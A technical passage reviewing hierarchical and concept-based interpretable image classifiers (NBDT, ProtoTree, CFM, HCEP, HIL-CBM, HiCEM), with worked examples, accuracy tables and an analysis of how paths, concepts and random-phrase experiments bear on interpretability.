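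Frosst and Hinton don't quantify the small gain in accuracy from averaging all the leaves. They also don't report results for the greedy path, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy a tree loses by following one branch at a time.

### NBDT

Wan and colleagues did measure this. Their NBDT uses the same product as the CFM and also has one leaf per class. It sets each internal node's weights to the average of an ordinary network's weights for the classes below that node, so the node's score for an image is the average of the network's scores for those classes.

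This averaging can give the wrong branch the higher probability at the root. Suppose a simplified tree has one step below each main branch, and the network gives the cat a score of 8, five other animals −1 each and four vehicles 1 each. The ordinary network would answer "cat" with high confidence. But the animals average 0.5 and the vehicles 1, so the root gives the vehicles a probability of 0.62, and a greedy path ends at one of them. The animal node gives almost all its probability to the cat, which ends up with about 0.38, against 0.16 for each vehicle, so choosing the most probable leaf gives the right answer.

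Wan and colleagues call the greedy method hard inference and choosing the best leaf soft inference. They favour soft inference because a confident decision lower in the tree can outweigh an uncertain mistake near the root. In a hard tree, later decisions cannot correct an earlier mistake, which Li and colleagues describe as zero tolerance of mistakes.

The training method affected accuracy more than the inference method did. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 network had 75.92% accuracy. Running its last layer as a tree, without further training, reduced this to 61.93% with soft inference and 57.63% with hard inference. Wan and colleagues then trained the network with a tree supervision loss, which adds the negative logarithm of the true class's path probability to the usual loss. They gradually increased the weight of this added term, because the class weights mean little early in training. Accuracy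 rose to 77.09% with soft inference, slightly above the original network, and to 74.29% with hard inference.

Another loss treats the choice at each node as a separate classification problem. Hard inference was less accurate with this loss than with the one based on path probabilities, both on CIFAR-100 (73.23% against 74.29%) and on TinyImageNet (58.89% against 61.60%). This is surprising, because the loss trains each choice separately and hard inference relies on every choice being right. For a single correct label, both losses contain the same logarithms, so the difference presumably comes from how they weight the nodes. The path loss counts the root for every image and a lower node only for images whose correct class lies below it. This puts more emphasis on the early decisions, where a mistake does the most damage to hard inference.

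### ProtoTree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, trained a soft tree and then made it hard. Their ProtoTree has no named concepts. Each node contains a prototype, a learned vector that corresponds to a small patch of a training photograph, such as a bird's red chest. A neural network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a vector for each cell. The node finds the cell whose vector is closest to the prototype, at distance d, and the probability of going right is

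exp(−d)

The probability of going right is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for a distant one. The probability of going left is 1 minus that value, so a left turn means the prototype is absent.

As in Frosst and Hinton's trees, each leaf holds a distribution over the classes. During training, the prediction is the average of these distributions, weighted by path probability. Nauta and colleagues tested two simpler rules for use after training. One uses only the leaf with the highest path probability. The other follows a greedy path, going right at each node where the probability of doing so exceeds 0.5 and left otherwise. On the 200 bird species, accuracy was 82.20% with averaging, 82.19% with the highest-probability leaf and 82.07% with the greedy path.

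The greedy path gave the same answer as the full average for 98.7% of the test images. On the standard test set of 5,794 photographs, the two methods would disagree on about 75, and the greedy path would get only seven or eight fewer right. Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another or been offset by corrections on other images.

Nauta and colleagues describe both rules as deterministic and present a single path as the explanation for either. That path fully explains the answer only under the greedy rule, which uses just the nodes it visits, about eight on average. The other rule finds the best leaf by comparing all the leaves, which also involves the rest of the roughly 200 prototypes.

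### The cost of following one path

Following the greedy path can reduce accuracy much more than it does in ProtoTree. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Hierarchical Category Structure Learning and Large-Scale Image Classification*, sorted images into 1,000 classes with a two-level tree that had up to 32 branches at each node. With the same tree and image features, the greedy path gave the correct class for 56.1% of the images, while a search that kept the five most probable partial paths at each level gave the correct class for 61.2%.

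The table shows the accuracy of both methods in each model. The NBDT figures are for WideResNet, the larger of the two networks Wan and colleagues used in this comparison.

| Model and data | Best leaf or path | Greedy path | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBDT, CIFAR-10 | 97.55% | 97.55% | 0.00 |
| NBDT, CIFAR-100 | 82.97% | 82.21% | 0.76 |
| NBDT, TinyImageNet | 67.72% | 64.39% | 3.33 |
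| ProtoTree, 200 bird species | 82.19% | 82.07% | 0.12 |
| Qu and colleagues, 1,000 classes | 61.2% | 56.1% | 5.1 |

The loss tends to be larger where the model is less accurate. The 0.5 limit may explain this, at least for NBDT. The two methods can disagree only on images for which no leaf has more than half the probability, and a less accurate model probably has more of those. The limit doesn't apply to Qu and colleagues' tree, which scores each branch with its own sigmoid. The probabilities at a node therefore need not add up to 1, and two neighbouring branches can both have a probability of 0.9.

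Wang and Paschke report no accuracy for the CFM on the greedy path. They mention saving computation by keeping only the most promising branches at each node, but they don't test this. On CIFAR-10, where the CFM's accuracy is above 90%, greedy routing would probably change few answers. On the bird images, where its accuracy is about 66% and nodes have dozens of children, greedy routing could lower accuracy by several percentage points. A reader who follows the most probable branch at every step would also more often end at a different species from the one the model chose.

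## Models that recover a path of concepts before classifying

In the CFM, a decision path ends at the predicted class. Other models first find a path that describes the image, then give that description to a separate classifier. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal present a recent example, Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026). Like Wang and Paschke, they want to keep concepts such as "vehicle" out of the explanation for a cat.

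### Categories as averages, concepts as differences

HCEP needs a finished tree of categories. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues use the WordNet tree, which has 14 levels and up to 25 children per node. For CIFAR-100, they ask a language model to generate the tree. Each class's vector is the average of its training images' CLIP vectors, as in the CFM, and each larger category's vector is the average of its children's vectors.

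The model then builds a dictionary, which is the list of vectors it can combine to describe an image. Each entry is a category's vector minus its parent's, so the entry for polar bears represents what distinguishes them from bears in general. The root's vector is zero, so the top categories enter the dictionary unchanged. If the dictionary contained the category vectors themselves, the shortest description of a cat photograph would be "cat" alone, without the broader categories above it.

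The entries along a path add up to the category at its end, because every vector in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Here is the same sum with invented vectors of three numbers (CLIP's have 768):

| Category | Vector | Dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Cat | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

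The three entries add up to (4, 2, 1), the vector for cats. A single photograph differs from the average cat, so HCEP multiplies each entry by a coefficient. For a photograph at (4.2, 1.8, 1.3), the coefficients 1.05, 0.9 and 1.3 reproduce its vector exactly. A real CLIP vector has 768 numbers, which a handful of entries can't reproduce exactly, so some of the image always remains unexplained.

### The search down the tree

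HCEP adapts a standard method called orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the dictionary entry closest in direction to the unexplained remainder and recalculates all the coefficients to minimize the error. The standard method treats all entries alike, so it can pick both "animal" and "vehicle" for the same photograph. HCEP considers only the children of the node it chose last. In the example, it picks "animal", which leaves a remainder of (0, 1.8, 1.3). Adding "mammal" reduces this to (0, 0, 1.3), and "cat" accounts for the rest.

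HCEP uses a beam search to recover from early mistakes. The search extends several partial paths at once, keeps those with the smallest error, and uses the path with the smallest error at the end as the explanation. It has no trained weights or branch probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues keep 8 paths for ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), 16 for CIFAR-100 and 32 for ImageNet.

When a parent below the root has exactly two children, the published formulas give them opposite dictionary entries, because the average of two vectors lies halfway between them. HCEP ignores the sign when it compares directions and allows negative coefficients, so the two children tie. Suppose that mammal's only other child is the dog, at (4, 2, −1). Its dictionary entry is (0, 0, −1), the opposite of the cat's, so a path to "dog" with a last coefficient of −1.3 describes the cat photograph as well as the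 path to "cat" does. Higher in the tree, the next levels may fit one branch better and break the tie, but nothing can break a tie between two leaves.

### When the search should succeed

Nguyen and colleagues describe the geometry that would suit this kind of search. All the descendants of a category should lie within a cone around its vector, and the cones of sibling categories should not overlap, so that each category belongs to only one branch. The step from parent to child should be at right angles to the parent's vector, so that a more specific vector expresses the general category just as strongly. Siblings should also be evenly spread around their parent. For a tree with L levels and b children per node, the last two conditions require at least L + b − 1 dimensions. That is 38 for their WordNet tree, far fewer than CLIP's 768.

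The guarantee that the search finds the full path depends on a different condition. With all entries scaled to length one, each wrong entry that the search could choose is approximated as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the correct entries. The search is guaranteed to find the path if the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every wrong entry. Restricting the search to one branch leaves fewer wrong entries, so the guarantee covers cases that it doesn't cover for ordinary matching pursuit. It assumes that the search is already in the right branch and that the image is an exact combination of the path's entries. It doesn't cover the cat and the dog in the example, because the dog's entry is −1 times the cat's, which makes the total exactly 1.

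CLIP's image vectors seem to fit the desired geometry fairly well. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that most branches were compact and well separated. The differences between children and parents were also nearly at right angles to the parents, which was not the case for random pairs. But this second result follows partly from defining each parent as the average of its children. The differences between the children and their average always add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent's vector do too. Individual children could still deviate from a right angle, so the result is still some evidence about CLIP, but weaker than it first appears.

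### Results

Nguyen and colleagues score the recovered entries against a reference path, the route through the taxonomy to the image's true class. Precision is the share of recovered entries that are on the reference path, and recall is the share of the reference path that the method recovered. A WordNet category can have several parents, so they use the valid path closest to the recovered one as the reference. They report precision, recall and accuracy only in plots, without printed values.

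The first test of HCEP used artificial data generated from a tree with seven levels and three children per node. The tree had 2,187 leaf categories, with five slightly noisy vectors drawn from each. On this data, which was built to suit its search, HCEP had higher precision and recall than ordinary matching pursuit.

On real images, they compared HCEP with three other interpretable methods:

- ordinary matching pursuit on the same dictionary
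- a concept bottleneck trained to predict the tree's categories from CLIP vectors
- a hierarchical nearest-neighbour method, which walks down the tree and picks the closest category at each level

HCEP had the highest precision and recall of the four on CIFAR-100, ImageNette and ImageNet, with accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues call competitive. When they trained on only 12 or 25 ImageNet images per class, HCEP also had the highest accuracy of the four. They argue this is because a few images are enough for a usable average, while the concept bottleneck has to learn a classifier from them. Keeping 32 partial paths instead of one improved precision and took little extra time, and replacing CLIP with SigLIP led to similar gains.

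### What precision and recall measure

The reference path comes from the class label and the taxonomy, and nobody checked whether the photographs show the properties along it. When each class has only one path, a method that reaches the right leaf automatically gets 100% precision and recall. A method that goes wrong only at the last of five steps gets 80% for both. Precision and recall are therefore close to classification accuracy with partial credit for near misses.

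They also favour methods that must produce a connected path, which ordinary matching pursuit and the concept bottleneck need not do. The hierarchical nearest-neighbour method does produce such a path, so HCEP's advantage over it is more informative than the comparisons with the other two.

None of this tests grounding. The dictionary entry for polar bears includes typical differences in background as well as in fur. To describe an entry in words, Nguyen and colleagues can optionally find the ten descriptive phrases whose CLIP text vectors are closest to it and ask GPT-5 to summarise them. For the polar bear, GPT-5 wrote "thick matte white fur blending with snow", but none of the ten phrases mentions snow, and one is "White cue ball". The prompt names both categories, so GPT-5 may have added the snow from its general knowledge of polar bears.

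Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that HCEP may also produce incorrect paths when its taxonomy is noisy, and that it assumes every image belongs to one of the classes. They suggest that a large unexplained remainder could flag unusual images, but they don't test this.

### From the path to the class

The last entry of a complete path belongs to a single class, so finding the whole path is enough to classify the image. For example, "cat minus mammal" occurs only on the path to the cat, whereas a phrase such as "pointed ears" could apply to several animals.

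HCEP uses a trained linear classifier to choose the final class rather than outputting that class directly. The classifier's input is a list of the coefficients, with one place for each dictionary entry and zeros for entries off the path. For the example photograph, the list contains 1.05 for animal, 0.9 for mammal and 1.3 for cat. Two images with the same path can have different coefficients and so be assigned to different classes.

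For example, if the search settles ties in favour of "cat", a dog photograph gets the path to "cat" with a negative last coefficient. The classifier can learn that a negative value there means "dog" and so answer correctly, but a person who saw only the path would get the wrong explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the classifier's prediction differs from the leaf of the recovered path. Their hierarchical nearest-neighbour method records its path as ones and zeros, so the path determines the class in that method. Replacing HCEP's coefficients with ones in the same way would show how much of its accuracy depends on information that isn't in the path.

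### Two levels of prediction

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-CBM, which uses two levels of concepts without any search. Both concept layers receive the same image features. One scores general concepts, which a linear classifier uses to predict categories such as "dog". The other scores specific concepts, which a second classifier uses to predict classes such as "Tibetan mastiff", and neither classifier receives the other's prediction.

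Two losses encourage the levels to agree during training. A visual loss compares saliency maps for the two concept layers, so that both depend on the same part of the image. A semantic loss favors high scores for the correct class and its correct category together. With the semantic loss, the specific class belonged to the predicted category for 89.64% of the bird photographs and 84.40% of the ImageNet ones, up from 87.51% and 80.75% without it. The remaining photographs still got contradictory pairs, such as "golden retriever" and "cat".

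Xie and colleagues compare this to the way people recognise a dog before its breed. In their results, however, the specific classifier was more accurate even for the general category. The general classifier found the right category for 81.50% of the ImageNet photographs, while looking up the category of the specific classifier's prediction gave the right one for 87.77%. On the bird photographs, the figures were 83.08% and 84.32%.

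HIL-CBM's accuracy on specific classes was 75.35% on the birds and 75.54% on ImageNet. The Label-Free CBM, a flat concept bottleneck model, reached 74.31% and 71.95%. Giving the flat model as many concepts as both of HIL-CBM's layers combined added less than 0.2 percentage points. Xie and colleagues credit the hierarchical structure for the difference, and their tests suggest that the consistency losses account for most of it. Without those losses, HIL-CBM reached 73.90% and 72.03%, about the same as the flat model.

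### Concepts split into sub-concepts

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces HiCEM, which has a hierarchy of concepts rather than classes. HiCEM builds on the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. A CEM computes one vector for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the concept's probability.

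Such vectors can contain much more than the concept's name describes. In a digit-addition task, Hill and colleagues withheld some concept labels, such as "the first digit is 6". A CEM was right 92% of the time, compared with 23% for a bottleneck that gives each concept a single score. The CEM's vectors must have carried information about the digits that the remaining labels did not provide, a form of information leakage.

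HiCEM uses this extra information to find sub-concepts. Hill and colleagues collect a CEM's vectors for a concept such as "contains vegetables" and use them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few recurring features. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, perhaps "contains onions", and the images that activate it become its positive examples. The researchers do this separately for images with and without the parent concept, then train HiCEM on both the parent concepts and the sub-concepts.

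In HiCEM, the probability of a parent concept comes from its sub-concepts:

p = ½ × (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that imply the parent, and p⁻ is the highest among those that imply its absence. If onions have a probability of 0.9 and the most likely sub-concept that implies no vegetables has 0.3, the probability of vegetables is ½ × (0.9 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.8. The calculation goes from specific concepts to general ones, the opposite direction to a path down a class tree. A linear layer then predicts the class from the vectors of all the parent concepts, so the prediction doesn't follow a single path.

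The extra level reduces accuracy only slightly. On the birds, HiCEM reached 74%, against 76% for the CEM and 80% for a network without concepts. On ImageNet, HiCEM reached 78%, the CEM 79% and the network without concepts 77%. Hill and colleagues also checked the sub-concepts against known concepts that they had held back, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 on five datasets, but they cover only sub-concepts that had already matched a known concept at above 0.7. The rest were left out of the finished model. The scores therefore don't show what share of the discovered features is meaningful.

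*Digging Deeper* (2026) adds a third level to HiCEM, so that "apple" can split into variants such as "red apple". The paper evaluates this level only on computer-generated kitchen scenes, because the other datasets don't have labels that detailed.

### Soft trees over all the concepts

In *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models* (2024), Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales use a convolutional network to extract concepts from an image and a soft decision tree to classify the image from those concepts. The concepts are not arranged in levels. The network and the tree can learn together. Rodríguez and colleagues report competitive results on two image datasets.

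Unlike the CFM, this tree doesn't have a separate set of concepts for each node. If every node weights every input, as in Frosst and Hinton's trees, a node that separates cats from dogs can use the concept "side doors" just as the root can. The path then shows the order of the branches but doesn't narrow down which concepts were used at each one.

### Trees of parts and attributes

Qu and Yatskar use "path" in yet another sense in *LLM-based Hierarchical Concept Decomposition for Interpretable Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2024). They ask GPT-4 to divide a type of object into parts, such as a dog's head, mouth and tongue. GPT-4 then lists three to seven attributes for each part and fills in their values for each class. A path from the root to a leaf gives one description, for example that an American crow's eyes are rounded. CLIP compares every description with the image.

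Each part has its own linear classifier. The "eye" classifier, for example, predicts a dog's breed from descriptions of eyes alone. The model adds up the classifiers' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total, so every path contributes to every prediction.

Qu and Yatskar tested the model on 20 classes from each of six datasets. On birds it reached 87.1%, compared with 81.9% for LaBo and 88.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. On dogs it reached 92.7%, slightly above the linear classifier's 90.6%.

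Because CLIP scores whole photographs, the "eye" classifier can pick up information about a dog's coat. Qu and Yatskar also found that the attributes within each part had almost equal importance, so the attributes in a display of the most important ones would be chosen by very small differences.

### How the models compare

The table includes the CFM for comparison. For Rodríguez and colleagues, it assumes a standard soft tree.

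| Model | What a node is | Whether the path determines the class | Which concepts can affect the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | A group of classes, or one class at a leaf | The path ends at the predicted class, but the model compares all leaves to choose it | All concepts in the tree; only those on the path affect its probability |
| HCEP | A category, represented by an average of image vectors | Not by itself, because a linear classifier also uses the coefficients | Entries on the path directly; other entries by competing in the search |
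| HIL-CBM | A general or specific class, each with its own classifier | No; the two predictions can contradict each other | For each prediction, the concepts in its own layer that have a non-zero weight |
| HiCEM | A concept or sub-concept | No; there is no path to a class | All parent concepts, and sub-concepts through their parents |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | A branching decision based on concepts | Only if the model uses a single leaf for its answer | All concepts, at any node |
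| Qu and Yatskar | A part, an attribute or an attribute's value | No; all paths contribute to the vote | All descriptions, through the classifiers for their parts |

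## What can be proved about concepts and paths

Some properties of these models follow from their equations alone, so they hold for any set of images. These properties show how a classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless phrases, how far a tree restricts this, and which steps of a path guarantee the path's class. They do not show that a concept's name matches what the model measures.

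### Why meaningless phrases can work

In the formula for the score of child k at a CFM node, moving the image vector z outside the sum over the phrase vectors t_j gives:

s_k = Σ_j (z · t_j) × W_jk = z · (Σ_j W_jk × t_j) = z · u_k

The node therefore compares the image with a single vector u_k for each child. The phrases affect the result only through the vectors that their weighted sums can form. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If there are as many phrases with linearly independent vectors as CLIP's vectors have dimensions (512 in the smaller version), the weighted sums can form every possible vector, so the node can reproduce any linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors.

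Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose that a cat photograph lies at (0.96, 0.28) and a dog photograph at (0.28, 0.96). The vector (1, −1) separates them, with a score of 0.68 for the cat and −0.68 for the dog. Now take two nonsense phrases that Wang and Paschke give as examples of random concepts, and suppose that "river bright stone" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "glowing arc monument" the vector (0.8, 0.6). Weights of −5 and 5 produce the separating vector:

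−5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1, −1)

The cat photograph has activations of 0.80 and 0.936 on the two phrases, and 5 × (0.936 − 0.80) is again 0.68. The arithmetic would be the same if the phrases at those positions were "soft fur" and "pointed ears".

A node with only one of these phrases could not separate the two photographs. The phrase has a positive activation for both, and a CFM node has no constant term, so the node would predict the same animal for both, whatever its weights. Limiting the number of phrases therefore limits what a node can compute.

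Too many phrases cause a different problem, because several sets of weights then give the same classifier. For example, with a third phrase at (1, 0), the weights −5, 5 and 0 still produce (1, −1), but so do −1.25, 0 and 1.75. "Glowing arc monument" has a weight of 5 in the first set and 0 in the second, although both sets give the same result on every image.

The flat models in Wang and Paschke's ImageNet experiment have 1,000 concepts in 512 dimensions. For each class, the weights can therefore change in at least 488 independent ways without changing any score, so two models that behave identically could have different lists of most heavily weighted concepts. The CFM divides the same total among five nodes, about 200 each. As long as a node's concepts are linearly independent, any change to its weights changes some score, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to read the tree's weights.

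### The proposition about random concepts

Wang and Paschke state two propositions about the CFM. Their preprint explains each one informally and does not write out a proof.

The first proposition (4.1) covers random concepts, whose vectors are independent random points on a sphere. It assumes that the classes are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier sorts every training image correctly. According to the proposition, a flat model still separates the classes with high probability once its number of concepts, R, is on the order of d, the number of dimensions. In a CFM with m internal nodes, each node needs its own set of concepts, also on the order of d, so the total is on the order of m × d.

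The claim about the flat model follows from the algebra, since d random vectors are almost certain to be independent. The stronger claim about the CFM, that fewer concepts are not enough, depends on the images. If all the images at a node lay at two points, one for each child, two random phrases would almost always separate them, even in 512 dimensions. If only one exact direction separates the children, fewer than d random phrases can almost never form it. Real images presumably fall between these cases.

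The factor m also depends on each node having its own phrases. If all nodes shared d random phrases, each node could form any vector it needed, and the tree would need only d phrases in total.

The assumption also has a gap, because a linear classifier may be able to separate the classes but not the groups that a tree puts them in. For example, four classes might lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier can pick out each corner, but if the root groups opposite corners together, no linear score separates the two groups, however many concepts the root has. Ward's method would avoid this grouping because it would merge neighbouring corners first, but a random tree could include it.

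### The proposition about meaningful concepts

The second proposition (4.2) assumes that every node has a small set of r′ concepts that separates its children with high probability, and that the node receives at least that many concepts. The CFM can then match the training accuracy of a flat model that uses all R concepts at once. This nearly restates the assumption, because the tree can find the right class if every node on a path can choose the right child. CLIP and the images determine whether a few phrases such as "whisker pads" can separate the children at each node.

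The rest of the proposition is that a path with ℓ internal nodes and r′ concepts at each uses at most ℓ × r′ concepts. This limit includes the concepts used to compute the path's own probability, but not those on other branches that can change which class is predicted.

The first proposition requires nodes that are hard to separate with random phrases, and the second requires nodes that are easy to separate with a few meaningful ones. These requirements tend to conflict because making a node easier to separate generally helps random phrases too, as the case with two points shows. The tree encourages the use of meaning only to the extent that separating a node takes fewer meaningful phrases than random ones. Algebra cannot determine the size of that difference, which Wang and Paschke measure by experiment.

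### Growth rates and small trees

"On the order of" describes how a requirement grows and leaves out constant factors. This is informative for trees with hundreds of nodes, but less so for Wang and Paschke's main trees, which have four internal nodes, and their ImageNet tree, which has five.

If the constant is 1, a flat model needs 512 random concepts and a CFM with four nodes needs 2,048. On the five smaller datasets, the models have between 60 and 400 concepts in total, fewer than either model needs, so the proposition doesn't predict which will do better there. ImageNet's 1,000 concepts are more than the 512 a flat model needs but far fewer than the 2,560 a CFM with five nodes needs.

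The estimate of path length has a similar problem. For a balanced tree, Wang and Paschke take ℓ to be about log_b m, where b is the average number of children per node. In the CIFAR-10 tree, b is 3.25 and m is 4, so ℓ is about 1.2. If the 60 concepts are divided equally, with 15 per node, a prediction would use about 18 of them. But a path like the cat's passes through three internal nodes and can use 45.

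For ImageNet, the formula gives an impossible result. With five internal nodes and about 201 children each, log_b m is 0.3, which gives about 61 concepts per path. But every path includes the root, which alone would have about 200 concepts if the nodes shared them equally. The formula assumes a tree with many levels, while pruning produces a few nodes with very many children.

The saving would be much larger in the unpruned tree for the 200 bird species. That tree has 199 internal nodes, so 400 concepts allow about two per node. If the tree were balanced, a path would pass through about eight nodes and use about 16 concepts. But two concepts are very little to base a node's decision on, and Wang and Paschke found that accuracy fell as trees got deeper.

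### Fewer concepts and correct concepts

Both propositions limit how many concepts a prediction uses, but neither requires the concepts to be correct. If CLIP had swapped its vectors for "whisker pads" and "side doors", the model would still have the same set of vectors. Every statement about separability and path length would still hold, but the path to "cat" would list "side doors". HCEP's recovery guarantee has the same limitation, because it concerns the vectors in the dictionary and not their names.

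Limiting a node to a few concepts doesn't prevent leakage either. The node has fewer directions to use, but any of them can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. If cats are usually photographed indoors and CLIP's vector for "whisker pads" partly reflects indoor scenes, a node with only a few concepts, including that one, can use the background to recognise cats.

### Tests that a path does not need

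In a hard tree, a path guarantees its prediction, since every input that passes the same tests gets the same class. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) showed that many of a path's tests can be unnecessary for this guarantee. They define an abductive explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the class regardless of the other features' values, where no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A path is redundant if it tests more features than such a set contains.

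One of their examples is a tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a post:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | not tested | not tested | Skips |
| Short | New | not tested | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Known | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | Skips |

The path for a short follow-up post by a known author has three tests. The thread test isn't needed, because a short post by a known author is also classified as "Reads" in a new thread. The other two tests are necessary, because a long post would be skipped, and so would a follow-up by an unknown author. The explanation is therefore "short, with a known author".

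Izza and colleagues find such explanations by dropping one feature at a time and checking whether any path to a different class becomes possible. If none does, they leave the feature out. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and was negligible in their experiments.

Even in the smallest possible tree, almost every test on a path can be redundant. Suppose a tree has to answer "yes" if at least one of ten features is present. It must test them one after another, so one path records nine absences and then a presence, although the presence alone guarantees the answer. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of features and in whatever order the tree tests them.

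In published trees built with methods designed to produce small, readable trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe tested five squares when two were enough.

### What carries over to soft trees

The thread test is redundant because two leaves have the same prediction, and dropping the test can only move the post from one "Reads" leaf to the other. The CFM has one leaf per class, so its tests can't be redundant for this reason. If a hard tree has one leaf per class and its tests are independent, meaning that every combination of results is possible, no test on a path is redundant. Changing the result of any test on the path leads to another leaf, and so to another class.

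ProtoTree is closer to the trees that Izza and colleagues studied. Each of its nodes tests for one prototype, and several leaves can predict the same species. Under the greedy rule, some of the roughly eight tests on a path may be unnecessary, especially those that find a prototype absent.

The CFM's decisions are not independent, because every node uses the same image vector. The results of Izza and colleagues also cover only trees that test a single feature at each node, while the CFM's nodes combine many concepts. Even if every node on a CFM path is necessary, some concepts inside a node may be unnecessary.

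The invented cat and dog node from the account of path probabilities illustrates this. "Soft fur" contributed +0.12 to cat over dog, "sensory whiskers" −1.00 and "rounded facial whisker pads" +2.00. Suppose that across all photographs the activation of "soft fur" stays between 0.20 and 0.35, and that of "sensory whiskers" between 0.15 and 0.35. In the worst case for cat, "soft fur" contributes +0.08 and "sensory whiskers" −1.40, so the total is 0.68, which still favours cat. The activation of "rounded facial whisker pads" is therefore enough to guarantee the choice of cat over dog, and the other two concepts are redundant.

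This guarantee depends on the assumed ranges. A cosine can in principle be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the other two activations could take any value in that range, the total could fall to −2.40, and the node would favour the dog. To apply this kind of explanation to the CFM, a researcher would have to decide which combinations of activations count as possible.

A concept that is redundant for the choice still affects the probability. In the example, changing only the activation of "sensory whiskers" can raise the cat's probability from about 0.67 to 0.82 without changing which animal is most probable.

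A path through a soft tree doesn't guarantee the class at its leaf, because a leaf on another branch can still determine the prediction. The path may therefore leave out the information that decided the outcome. In a hard tree, the path guarantees the class but can include more tests than are needed to guarantee it.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

If a network learns its concepts from class labels, even perfect accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the intended ones. This is called an identifiability problem, because more than one set of concepts can fit the data. It is familiar from neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a logical rule computes the answer from them. Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed it as "reasoning shortcuts" in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

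For example, suppose that images can have stripes, spots, both or neither, and the correct label is "yes" if exactly one is present. A network that always reports both concepts wrongly still labels every image correctly. It reports an image with only stripes as having only spots, and an image with both as having neither. For each of the four kinds of image, two different reports lead to the correct label. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign reports to the four kinds of image and get every label right, but only one of them also gets every concept right.

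Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) take up the question for concept-based models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. These models usually learn the step from concepts to classes too, which leaves more room for error. Suppose the four kinds of image are now four separate classes. With a fixed rule, the class label reveals exactly which concepts are present, so a network with perfect accuracy must have both concepts right. If the model also learns the rule, it can classify every image correctly with any of the 24 ways of assigning the four combinations of concepts to the four classes, and a linear classifier can represent all of them.

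Training on concept labels removes much of this freedom if the labels describe the individual images. The bird labels that Koh and colleagues used didn't, because they were the same for every image of a species.

### Frozen concepts

The CFM differs from these models because its concept scores don't change during training. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), distinguishes concept semantics, the choice and meaning of the concepts, from concept grounding, how a model detects them in the data. In the CFM, a phrase defines each concept and CLIP detects it. Training on class labels adjusts only the weights, temperatures and class factors, so it can't reverse "whisker pads" or swap it with "pointed ears". The shortcuts in the stripes and spots example therefore can't develop during training, and if the "whisker pads" score responds to the wrong thing, the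 fault was already in CLIP.

Class labels can't corrupt a concept, but they still influence which phrases the model uses, because the selection step keeps those that best predict the classes. This step can favour a concept that was wrong from the start. Suppose CLIP's score for "sensory whiskers" mostly follows the presence of a sofa, and cats appear on sofas more often than dogs do. The selection step would then favour the phrase, and training could give it a large weight.

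An incomplete list of concepts makes this more likely. Knab and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models assume the concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the label. If they don't, the model either loses accuracy or gets the missing information through leakage. A CFM node that separates dozens of bird species with a limited set of phrases is unlikely to have a phrase for every difference between them. Training increases the weight of any activation that helps tell the species apart, whether or not it helps for the reason its name suggests.

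## Experiments that replace the concepts or the tree

Wang and Paschke tested how much the CFM depends on its concepts and its tree by replacing the concepts with nonsense phrases, then using a random tree, and then removing the model's components one at a time. If replacing a part of the model with nonsense hardly changes accuracy, the accuracy is not evidence that the part represents the concept it is labeled with.

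### Random phrases

Wang and Paschke credit earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Yan and colleagues, with showing that a flat model can stay accurate with random concepts. For their own test, they built a pool of phrases, each made of one to five random words from a list of about 500,000 English words. They trained a flat CLIP-based model and a CFM with four internal nodes on CIFAR-10, using only these phrases as concepts. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

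| Random phrases in total | CFM | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.11% | 63.46% |
| 16 | 41.90% | 72.02% |
| 32 | 60.76% | 84.01% |
| 64 | 75.95% | 89.78% |
| 128 | 86.30% | 91.26% |
| 256 | 88.94% | 92.25% |
| 512 | 90.39% | 92.63% |

A linear classifier on CLIP's full image vectors reaches 94.59% accuracy, and the flat model achieves most of that accuracy with 64 nonsense phrases. The tree is much less accurate than the flat model with 64 phrases, but only about two points less accurate with 512.

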